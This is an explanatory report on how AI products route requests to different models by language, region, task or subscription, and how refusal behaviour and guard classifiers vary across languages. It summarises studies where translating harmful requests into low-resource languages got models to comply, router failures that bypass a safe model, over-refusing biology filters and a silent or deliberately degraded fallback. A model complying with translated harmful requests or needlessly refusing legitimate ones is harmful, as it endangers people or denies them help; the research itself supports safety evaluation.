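# Uneven safety when AI systems send different languages to different models

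## What does it mean to route languages to different models?

Many AI products run on several language models. A component called the router chooses which model answers each request, and it can base that choice partly on the user's language. The models may differ in what they refuse and in how well they work outside English, so two people who ask the same product the same thing can get different protection from harm without knowing it. No published study appears to have measured this from end to end in a live product. The existing studies cover one model in several languages, several models in one language, or a router on its own.

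An imaginary assistant receives two requests. One asks how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught, and the other asks what to do for a dog that has just eaten rat poison. A good assistant refuses the first and quickly helps with the second. If the users send both requests again in Swahili, the intent behind each stays the same and both contain the words *mbwa* (dog) and *sumu* (poison), but the system may send them to a different model.

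The product first has to detect the language. Thai can be recognized by its script, but Swahili uses the same Latin letters as English. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, tests a router that should send all non-English text to a multilingual model. The router did so for 313 of 322 items. The nine it got wrong were all in Turkish, which also uses Latin letters, though the paper did not investigate the cause. Both models answered those nine correctly, so the mistakes did not reduce accuracy, but this result does not show whether such mistakes affect safety. Messages that mix languages are harder to classify. *AfroScope* (2026), a framework for identifying African languages, gives each text a single label, so a message half in Swahili and half in English has to be labeled as one or the other.

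Suppose detection works, and the router sends the English messages to model A and the Swahili ones to model B. Each model has had its own safety training, the part of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer safely. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, but it is a low-resource language, which means that little text exists for training and testing models in it. Model B might refuse the poisoner, help, or produce Swahili too poor to use. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found this last outcome often when testing models in ten African languages, including Swahili, and calls it "incidental non-assistance". A test that only counts harmful answers would score it as a success. But the dog's owner gets the same broken Swahili, and any protection it gives would presumably fade as the model's Swahili improves.

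The guard model comes last. It is a separate classifier that checks requests or answers for harm, and its accuracy can also vary by language. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model for answers that missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. Guard models can also flag harmless text. During work on the earlier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers tried translating only the harmful half of the training examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

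Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors occur because the classifier judges a message by its wording and not by what it does. The two dog requests illustrate this, since they share their most alarming words. In tests of five open systems in eleven languages, the systems were worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless look-alikes in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. The evidence that both errors share a cause is weaker, because most studies of false alarms and most studies of missed harm looked at different groups of speakers.

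A route is the full path a request takes, including the model, its filters, the operator's instructions to it and the terms on which it handles data. Declining a request is a refusal, and declining a harmless one, such as the owner's, is over-refusal. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Someone who translates a request into Swahili to get past a filter is attempting a jailbreak, while someone who writes in Swahili because they speak it is just using the product, though they may encounter the same weakness.

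### How a router chooses

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) treats the router as a layer separate from the models it chooses among. The router can choose a model before any of them responds, or it can try a small model first and pass the request to a larger one if the answer looks poor, which is called a cascade. Either way, it chooses using a fixed rule, a learned prediction, a risk filter, or a combination of these.

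With a fixed rule, the operator decides in advance which model handles a given region, language or subscription. *Structured Prompt Language* (2026), for example, contains a small routing table that sends Chinese, Japanese and Korean to the model Qwen2.5 and programming tasks to DeepSeek-Coder. There is a decent reason to route by language, since *Accuracy Is Speed* (2026) found that the best model in English at looking up stored values in long texts was not necessarily the best in Japanese or Chinese. The rule may also send users to a localised version, which is a model or product adapted to one country's language, law or norms. Usage limits also work by fixed rule. Under the design in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a "mini" version of each model took over once a user reached the limit.

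*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes open-source software that lets an operator combine thirteen types of signal into routing rules using Boolean logic (if conditions X and Y are both true, use model B). *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) lists language detection among those signals. Each routing decision can have its own chain of safety plug-ins, so the rule that picks the model may also pick the safety plug-ins, and a Swahili speaker could get a different model with different plug-ins.

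A learned router predicts from the request how well each model would answer and weighs that against cost. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes a commercial example from Amazon's cloud business. The operator picks two models from one family, names one as the baseline, and sets a margin. For each request, the service predicts the quality of both answers and uses the other model only if its answer is predicted to be better than the baseline's by at least that margin. AWS warns that the service is "only optimized for English prompts". A Swahili request may still get a prediction, but there is less reason to trust it, because Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* that success predictors trained in English estimated the probability of success less accurately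 in other languages. These routers also predict quality, which is different from safety.

A risk filter switches models when it detects danger. This switch is called a fallback, a term that also covers the switch at a usage limit. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If a classifier flags a request, such as one to write a software exploit, the system runs it again on a less capable model, shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back. The system blocks some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, without sending them to a second model.

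These filters already make mistakes in English. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. If a filter were worse in Swahili, Swahili speakers would see more needless fallbacks, or fewer necessary ones, even if the rest of the product were unchanged.

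Whether a weaker model is safer depends on the danger. Anthropic falls back to a weaker model because it is worried about capability. A model with less knowledge of virology can give less help to someone building a weapon. The dog poisoner needs no rare knowledge, so almost any model could help. The dog's safety therefore depends on whether the model refuses, and a small, cheap model may well be worse at that. OpenAI took the opposite approach in September 2025, when it began moving sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 built to handle them with more care, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, that Willison (2025) reproduced.

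"Routing" has another meaning inside a mixture-of-experts model, where a small network sends each piece of text to a few of the model's internal sub-networks, or "experts". In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that low-resource languages such as Swahili rely more on their own experts than high-resource languages do. This routing happens within a single model, whereas a product's router picks between separate models that may have different safety training and different filters.

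### Where unequal treatment comes from

Suppose Swahili speakers do get worse protection from some product. There are three places to look, and they call for different repairs.

One source of uneven safety is the model itself, which may behave differently from one language to the next. Azime and colleagues used an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) to score how safely each model handled the same prompts in English and in African languages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 76.0 out of 100 in English and averaged 32.2 in the African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 and 96.7. A product that ran only on Llama would treat English speakers and speakers of African languages unequally even without a router.

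Models also differ from one another in the same language. On the African-language prompts, those two models scored 96.7 and 32.2. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family as the top scorer, so some caution is warranted about the size of that lead. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that a Mistral model complied with a harmful request, answering in fluent Swahili, while a Llama model was relatively better at refusing in Swahili.

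The router can also create a safety gap between languages, even when each model behaves identically in every language. If one model is careful and another careless, and the router sends most English requests to the careful one and most Swahili requests to the careless one, Swahili speakers will get harmful answers more often. Testing either model alone would not reveal this gap. Each group's harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that get harmful help, depends on its mix of models.

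*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested several routers on 50 plainly harmful requests. Two of the open-source routers, built to save money by using a strong model only where it seemed worthwhile, sent 4% and 8% of the requests to the strong model. A third router sent 48%, about what random routing would send. In the pairing the paper tested for safety, the strong model, GPT-4o, refused all the requests when they came without any jailbreak, and the weak one, Mistral-7B, complied with all of them. The models are old now, and the experiment was about types of request rather than groups of users, but it shows that a router can undo the strong model's safety training by not using that model.

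The effects can also cancel out. Sending Swahili to a different model might be an operator's safest choice if that model refuses harmful requests in Swahili more reliably than the one it replaces.

### What a "safety guarantee" can mean

An operator who calls a product safe in every language might be referring to a written promise. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Turley said OpenAI's goal was "to always deliver answers aligned with our Model Spec", the company's document on how its models should behave. Such a promise can cover every model and language at once because it states an aim. It doesn't include a figure for how often the product meets that aim.

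A tested rate applies only to the prompts, language and route that were tested. Most developers have published little such testing outside English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 top-ranking models that came with a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five reported safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Grading can also be less reliable in some languages. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), a guard model used as the grader agreed with human labels on all 50 Korean test cases but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. The human graders read the Swahili answers in Korean translation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

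The strongest meaning of "safe" is that the product gives the poisoner no help on any route, whatever the model, filter and language, so a single route that helps makes the product unsafe in this sense.

A test of one route in English establishes none of these for the other routes. An operator with two models, two guard settings and twelve languages has 48 combinations, and the English test covers one. It can't show that the written promise is being kept on the other 47, and it doesn't provide a rate for any of them. An operator who relies on it may even choose the wrong model for other languages. In the scores from Azime and colleagues, Gemma 4 E4B beat AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, by 82.2 to 77.4 in English. In the African languages, Gemma scored 46.3 and AfriqueQwen scored 55.1, so an operator who chose by the English scores would have given African-language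 users the worse model.

Something similar happens with new kinds of request, even when the language stays the same. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) chose the safest of 44 models using some categories of harmful request, then tested the choice on categories they had held back. The chosen model gave harmful answers about 11% of the time, although for each held-back set another model in the pool gave none. The model with the least harm overall also refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

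An English result is still some evidence about the other routes, and it is better evidence the more they have in common with the one tested. GPT-5.6 Luna's English score would have predicted its scores in the African languages to within about two points, while Llama 3.1 8B's would have been off by more than forty. An operator can't tell from the English score alone which of these cases applies.

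## Where do region, task and subscription already decide which model answers?

Several widely used products already choose a model based on where the user bought the device, what the request is about, or what the user pays. Language often correlates with these factors, even when the router doesn't use it. Most people who buy a phone in Shanghai write in Chinese, so a router that sorts users by place also roughly sorts them by language.

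### Apple Intelligence in mainland China

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features in Apple's recent phones and computers. In most countries, a user can let the assistant Siri pass hard questions to ChatGPT. In mainland China, Qwen, a family of models from the e-commerce company Alibaba, replaces ChatGPT. Developers could try the Chinese version from November 4, 2026, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). On December 2, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that the public release was scheduled for that month with the iOS 27.3 update.

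Constantin (2026) reported in *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* that most of Apple's AI features in China, such as live translation and notification summaries, run on Apple's own models. Qwen is available inside Siri, the writing tools and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees. According to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), users choose whether to turn Qwen on, and Apple asks permission before sending it a question, document or image. The buttons also name the model, so if the owner of the poisoned dog points an iPhone at the box of rat poison and taps "Ask Qwen", they know whose model is answering. On a phone from another country, the request would go to ChatGPT, which has had different safety training.

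Other parts of the route are harder to see. According to Constantin, Apple trained a China-only model with Alibaba's help, so even answers under Apple's own name may come from a different model. MacDailyNews reports that the phones send cloud requests to servers in China and download a local mechanism for filtering content. 凤凰网's *iOS 27代码确认* (2026) reports that privacy text in a test version of iOS 27 attributes the safety mechanism to a local partner. BGR's older report, *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, said Alibaba would censor and filter the output.

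So a user who never turns Qwen on may still get a different model and filter from a user elsewhere. The privacy text tells users that the filter exists, but neither 凤凰网 nor MacDailyNews mentions a notice when the filter changes or blocks an answer. According to 凤凰网, the system can also download component updates automatically. If those updates include the filter, its behaviour could change without a new version of iOS, and earlier safety test results would no longer apply.

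Reports differ on how much of the Chinese version uses Qwen. In August, 凤凰网 described Qwen as the underlying AI capability of the whole version. Constantin's account draws on Apple's October announcement and is probably more reliable. If it is right, a test of Qwen would miss most of the features, rather than covering nearly all of them as the August description implies.

Where a phone was bought seems to decide whether it uses this route. MacDailyNews reports that iPhones sold in mainland China, which have model numbers ending in CH/A, keep the Chinese version even when their owners travel abroad. BGR, citing Bloomberg, reported that people who bought their device overseas would keep the original version. Both accounts are second-hand, and BGR's describes the plan rather than the finished product, but they are consistent. If they are right, an English speaker who bought an iPhone in Shanghai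 would still be on the Chinese route in Nairobi, while someone typing Chinese on a phone bought in Nairobi would not.

To use the Chinese version, the owner has to set both the phone and Siri to English or Simplified Chinese, and the phone must be an iPhone 15 Pro or a newer supported model. The version is the same in either language. A Tibetan speaker could presumably set the phone to Chinese and still type a question to Qwen in Tibetan, so this setting doesn't guarantee that messages are in a language Apple supports.

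The separate version exists for legal reasons. 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, writes that Chinese law permits only Chinese AI models. MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026) describes a looser restriction, saying that the rules in practice require foreign companies to work with local providers. The MacRumors account fits better with the fact that China's internet regulator registered an on-device service of Apple's own in July.

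That registration covered only the iPhone, so a person's phone and laptop can have different AI features even if both came from the same shop. Features can also come and go quickly. Apple Intelligence briefly went live for some Chinese users in March, before it had approval. In August, Apple published a guide to connecting Macs to Qwen and withdrew it in less than a day.

Google's Gemini models power Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant, in most countries, according to 9to5Mac, but the December release in China leaves Siri AI out. The systems in China and elsewhere will therefore differ in capability as well as in safety training and filters. None of this coverage includes a safety test of either system.

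### Localised versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI instead adapts its own model to a country. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 6, 2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia that adds the local curriculum and teaching methods to ChatGPT Edu, its education version. Students presumably reach this version through a school account, so access depends on enrolment rather than the language of the message. The post doesn't name the underlying model or mention any safety testing in Estonian.

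OpenAI sets limits on localisation at two levels. Some red lines apply wherever its models run, including in projects with governments. The company says it won't let its models enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance, or be used for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes stricter promises for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also identify anything added. People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which seems to include what to do for a poisoned dog.

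On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* on a project that would test these limits. OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

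OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the UAE government would use this version. Other people in the country would keep the global ChatGPT, which would withhold content that Emirati law prohibits and tell users when it does so. So two people in the UAE, both writing in Arabic, could get different models because one works for a ministry.

The plan for the global version matches the written policy, because a notice accompanies any content removed to comply with the law. The government version is harder to reconcile with the policy, because a chatbot that favoured the monarchy's position would change the balance of the facts, which OpenAI has promised that localisation won't do. But OpenAI made that promise about its own consumer products, and a version built with G42 for government staff may not be one. In that case only the red lines would clearly apply, and OpenAI would have to judge whether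 a political slant in its own customer's chatbot amounts to manipulation.

The report describes talks whose details are still open, and what OpenAI agrees to build may differ from what a customer hopes for. Still, the case shows a weakness in relying on notices. A product can show a notice when a filter deletes a paragraph, but a model trained to describe a government more warmly produces an ordinary-looking answer, with no obvious place to attach one.

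Albergotti explains that OpenAI adapts its existing model for each country through further training, because training a new one from scratch would cost too much. Developers also do much of their safety training at this late stage, so the extra training could change what the model refuses, even if it was meant only to improve the model's Arabic. An operator would need to repeat the safety tests on the localised version to find out.

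### Requests that trip a filter

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat some requests differently because of their subject, mainly those about cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove an obstacle to large-scale attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but added safeguards because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

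Attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a careful programmer or from a thief who has stolen the code. OpenAI therefore also considers who is asking. Its classifiers look for suspicious activity, and people who do legitimate security work can apply for trusted access. OpenAI warned that the classifiers might interfere with such work while it was still adjusting them.

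For the later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes an extra automated check that can delay an answer. While the check runs, the product may offer to send the request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check. The user can accept or wait. OpenAI says its products "will not silently switch models through this control", but that promise doesn't cover its separate mechanism for rerouting sensitive conversations or any other feature.

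If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that the system classifies as risky, the check may temporarily run on everything that account sends to the two stronger models, Sol and Terra. OpenAI also planned for activity in Codex, its coding product, to count against the same account in ChatGPT. A security researcher could then wait longer than usual for an answer to an unrelated question, such as one about dinner, and see a button offering a weaker model. The user decides whether to switch, but the delay gives them a reason to.

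Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 switch automatically by default. Which model takes over depends on the subject and on the model the user started with, as Anthropic sets out:

| What the classifier flags | Starting from Opus 5 | Starting from Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses, such as some virology | No fallback | Opus 5 |
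| A few skills used to build leading AI models | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The biology row shows that Anthropic ties the filter to a model's capability. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic doesn't consider it strong enough at long research tasks to need one. Opus 5.5 is stronger, so it has a fallback, which is Opus 5. Whether a question about toxins triggers a switch can therefore depend on which of these two similarly named models the user picked.

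Users can turn automatic switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they reword it or choose a weaker model. Switching back to the stronger model may not last, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The user's identity can also matter, because Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when it adjusts the filters, and it runs verification programs for security and life-science organizations.

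These notices reach people who use Anthropic's own apps. A company that builds a product on Anthropic's programming interface has to set up fallbacks itself. Until it does, a flagged request returns a technically successful response with a code for why the model stopped. People using that company's farming or health assistant depend on its developers to notice the code, choose a second model and tell them about it.

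### When the switch is silent

Anthropic's fallbacks may not always have been so visible. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) describes the launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reportedly sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 without telling users. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. The details deserve some caution, because Hyrax uses the episode to promote its automated code review product and relies heavily on other people's reports. According to Anthropic's current help page, all fallbacks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 come with a notice.

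The same account describes a second, less visible safeguard. When Fable 5 detected work on building advanced AI, Anthropic could deliberately make its answers worse by changing the model's instructions, altering its internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. A label naming Fable 5 would still have been correct, but for safety testing the altered model counts as a separate route.

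Anthropic had a serious argument for secrecy. Hyrax quotes it from a statement to *The Register*, a technology news site: "A hidden safeguard is harder to probe and work around." If attackers can see exactly when a filter acts, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through. To compensate, the company may have to broaden the filter, which would then catch more harmless requests. Anthropic still concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off and promised visible fallbacks.

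That seems right for ordinary users, who can't correct or report a mistake they don't know about. But the drawback Anthropic described is real, and it may affect some users more than others. If a visible filter has to be broader, the additional false alarms will fall on the users whose messages the classifier handles least accurately. Guard models from other developers have made more errors in some languages than in English, so speakers of those languages could plausibly get more than their share of false alarms.

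In one incident from the launch, text the user never typed may have caused a false alarm. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at a research institute of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier reacted to a bare "hello" in six sessions in a row. According to Hyrax, Famulare traced the problem to text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the names of connected tools. One tool's name mentioned the global burden of disease, which may have looked like dangerous biology. If that diagnosis is correct, writing the greeting in Swahili would not have helped, because the software would still have sent the English text that set off the filter.

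The classifier can fire rarely across all users but often for a small group, whether its members share a profession or a language. Anthropic said it fired in under 5% of sessions on average, while an outside analysis that Hyrax cites found that it fired in 20.9% of trials in one of Anthropic's own benchmark runs. Both figures can be right, since a benchmark may contain far more flagged subjects than normal use does.

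Neither company's help page on these filters gives error rates by language. The closest is Anthropic's comparison between categories, which it gives to explain its billing. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, hidden-reasoning and AI-development classifiers stop before the model has written anything, because it says false alarms were rarest in those categories as of September 2026. It gives no figures. If the biology classifier raised more false alarms in Hindi, Hindi speakers would pay for more wrongly refused requests.

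### Free and paid ChatGPT

Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* that OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to every tier in October 2026. Free users and those on the low-cost Go plan get GPT-6 Luna, while subscribers to the more expensive plans get GPT-6 Sol. This rule doesn't depend on the user's language, but price is still likely to separate language groups to some extent, because a monthly fee that is minor in Norway is a large expense in much of East Africa. Swahili speakers would therefore be more likely than Norwegian speakers to be using Luna.

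Whether that matters for safety depends on how the two models compare. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on both models to the GPT-6 system card, its public safety report. In August, it published side-by-side scores for the previous pair, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Each score is the share of difficult test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. On violent wrongdoing, Sol scored 95.9% and Luna 95.7%. On nonviolent wrongdoing, Sol scored 99.7% and Luna 99.0%.

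Luna failed about three times as often in the nonviolent category, 1.0% against 0.3%, a difference of seven conversations in a thousand. That absolute difference is a better guide to the size of the risk than the ratio, particularly because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its earlier models handled badly. OpenAI also ran the tests without the filters that surround the model in the real product. The scores therefore compare two models, not two complete routes, and don't measure the rate of harmful answers in everyday use.

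The more expensive model isn't safer on every measure. OpenAI compared both GPT-5.6 models with ChatGPT's previous model, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna's only statistically significant difference was on gore. Sol differed on gore and on disallowed sexual content, for which OpenAI applies an additional safeguard outside the model. So at least for this pair, people who pay less don't necessarily get a more dangerous model.

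On violent wrongdoing, updates seem to have affected safety scores more than the choice between Sol and Luna did. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% in its original version, 95.9% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June. That is a gain of 5.4 points under one product name, whereas Sol and Luna differed by 0.2 points. OpenAI cautions that its scores vary somewhat from run to run.

These are single scores for each category, so they don't show how either model does in a particular language. GPT-5.6 Luna held up well across several languages in the African-language test by Azime and colleagues, but GPT-6 Luna is a new model, so an operator would have to test it separately.

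The subscription can also change which filters apply. OpenAI's extra check on cybersecurity and biology requests covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not Luna, so requests on a plan that offered only Luna would never have triggered it. That could be sensible if Luna isn't capable enough to be much use to an attacker. But a test of the expensive plan would include a filter that users of the cheap plan don't have.

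### Separating language from the other triggers

None of these products is documented as choosing a model by the language of the message, though an operator could easily add such a rule. Even without one, a survey might find that Chinese speakers get different answers from English speakers, and readers could easily blame language-based routing when the cause was routing by region, task or subscription.

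Apple's arrangement is unusually useful for separating the causes, because the phone's origin and the user's language can vary independently. A tester could send the same requests in English and Simplified Chinese from an iPhone bought in Shanghai and one bought in Nairobi. If the answers differ between the phones in both languages, the cause is probably the route. If Chinese gets worse answers than English on both phones, the models are probably weaker in Chinese. A difference that appears only in Chinese on the Shanghai phone would suggest a combination of the two, such as a local filter that reacts mainly to Chinese words.

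The tester would have to keep the optional parts the same, comparing a phone with Qwen turned on to one with ChatGPT turned on. They would also need to separate requests that Chinese law restricts from requests that are dangerous anywhere. Otherwise, a refusal to discuss a political event would count toward safety just as a refusal to help poison a dog does.

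## How much does safety vary with the language and with the model?

In 2023, harmful requests that GPT-4 refused in English often succeeded after translation. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated a standard set of harmful English requests with Google Translate and tested GPT-4 in twelve languages. GPT-4 gave harmful help on fewer than 1% of the requests in English and on 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% counts a request if it worked in any of several low-resource languages, so a person writing in only one would have got harmful help less often.

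The figure is now out of date, although researchers still quote it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies, compares it with a rate below 15% for high-resource languages and reports that research consistently finds models less safe in languages with less text. The newest studies are much less consistent. Some find gaps of twenty points or more, others find almost none, and some models are least safe in English.

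*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a fairly small gap between English and five other languages in one open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to the same requests in the other languages, a rate of 9.3%. The paper describes the drop from an earlier figure of 79% as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That may be right, but the comparison is loose because the model, the requests and the way of counting all differ. The samples are also small. Each language produced between five and eight unsafe answers, and the 24% rate for one type of request in Yoruba is based on six unsafe answers that no Yoruba speaker checked. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that translating requests into four African languages was ineffective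 on its own against five commercial chatbots.

The studies in this section sent requests straight to the models, not through a router. Most gave the same requests to several models in several languages, which makes it possible to ask how much the answer depends on the language and how much on the model.

### Models that are less safe in English

For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers to 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The answers came from 16 models, each run at up to four randomness settings, which the paper counts as 61 "model configurations". Most are small, fast models such as Claude Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini Flash. They are no longer new, but a router built to save money would pick models of this kind.

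A model may give a harmful answer because it is unsafe in general, because the request is hard to recognise as harmful, or because something goes wrong only in Swahili. The harmful-answer rate doesn't separate these causes, so the researchers used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Here the models are the pupils, the requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

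The method estimates four main quantities. Model robustness (θ) is how safely a model behaves in general. Prompt hardness (β) is how difficult a request is to handle safely in English. Language difficulty (γ) is how much harder all the requests become in a given language, and the prompt-by-language gap (τ) is whatever extra difficulty one request has in one language after the other effects are taken out. The probability of a safe answer is

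$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The two smaller terms are α, which measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and δ, which adjusts for a model that is unusually good or bad in one language. English is the zero point, so γ, τ and δ are all zero there.

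With invented numbers, suppose the model has a robustness of 2, the dog poisoner's request has a hardness of 0, and α is 1. The chance of a safe answer in English is then about 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request and another 1.5 to this one, the chance falls to 50%. Most of that drop is specific to this request in Swahili, so an operator should check the request's Swahili wording before deciding that the model is bad at Swahili.

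The real harmful-answer rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, averaged over the ten languages. Surprisingly, English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of the DeepSeek model and two of the five Claude configurations. Across the Grok configurations, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

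Models could look safe in Bengali simply because they didn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, and only 2.2% of its answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed that it hadn't understood. Removing those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

When the researchers repeated the test with a different set of requests, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations had joined that group and eight Grok configurations had left it. So the reversal appeared with both sets of requests, but whether a particular model is least safe in English seems to depend on what it is asked.

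Even after the adjustment for general language difficulty, 44% of the requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, both low-resource languages, were harder than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less predictable in low-resource languages, where more requests got a refusal on one attempt and help on another. A tester who sends each request only once could easily miss this inconsistency.

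Because of this reversal, a product that sent all requests to one of these Grok models would give harmful answers to English speakers more often than to Bengali speakers. Sending only the English requests to a different model could narrow the gap.

### What a bypass rate leaves out

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports much larger numbers. The study tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and the models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The bypass rate is the percentage of requests answered safely in English that the model then answered unsafely after translation. For example, it is a bypass if a model refuses to help the dog poisoner in English but helps in Swahili.

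This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains by translating, but it can't show that a model is less safe in English, because it counts only requests that the model handled safely in English. If a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 10 others in Bengali, its bypass rate in Bengali is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, even though it gives half as many harmful answers in Bengali. Some bypasses may also be due to chance. A model that refuses a borderline request on some attempts and not on others could refuse it in English and help in Swahili even if the language made no difference.

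The bypass rate is also a poor basis for ranking models. Migone calculated it under three schemes that estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though the answers were the same. A likely reason is that each model's rate is based on a different set of requests. If a model handles the hardest requests safely in English, they count toward its bypass rate in 78 languages, but if it fails them in English, they don't count, so the safer model can score worse.

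Bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, and this pattern was broadly similar across models. Broken translations, which Migone names as a confounder, may explain some of it. The models also differed in how they handled the families, and these differences are better supported because they remained after every control in the study.

An earlier press release by Welo Data (2026), where Migone is vice president of research and innovation, was less careful. It appears to describe a previous version of the same study, with 210,000 model-prompt pairs. It called the gap "systematic, not incidental", reported the largest increases in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families, and didn't mention broken translations. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in large gaps. The results may still be right, but the later paper is a more reliable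 source for them.

### Changing the model within one language

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in twelve South Asian languages. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them. GPT-4o sorted the 60,000 answers into safe, unsafe, refused and ambiguous. The last column of the table shows how much each model's safe rate varied between languages, as a standard deviation in percentage points.

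| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Safe | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 83.7% | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% | 60.4% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% | 78.7% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6% | 22.1% | 56.9% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.7% | 22.7% | 56.4% | 12.2 |
| Cohere Command A | 12.9% | 8.8% | 59.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.7% | 16.1% | 58.5% | 5.5 |
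| Cohere Command R | 33.5% | 11.2% | 33.8% | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 45.5% | 35.3% | 12.9% | 11.0 |
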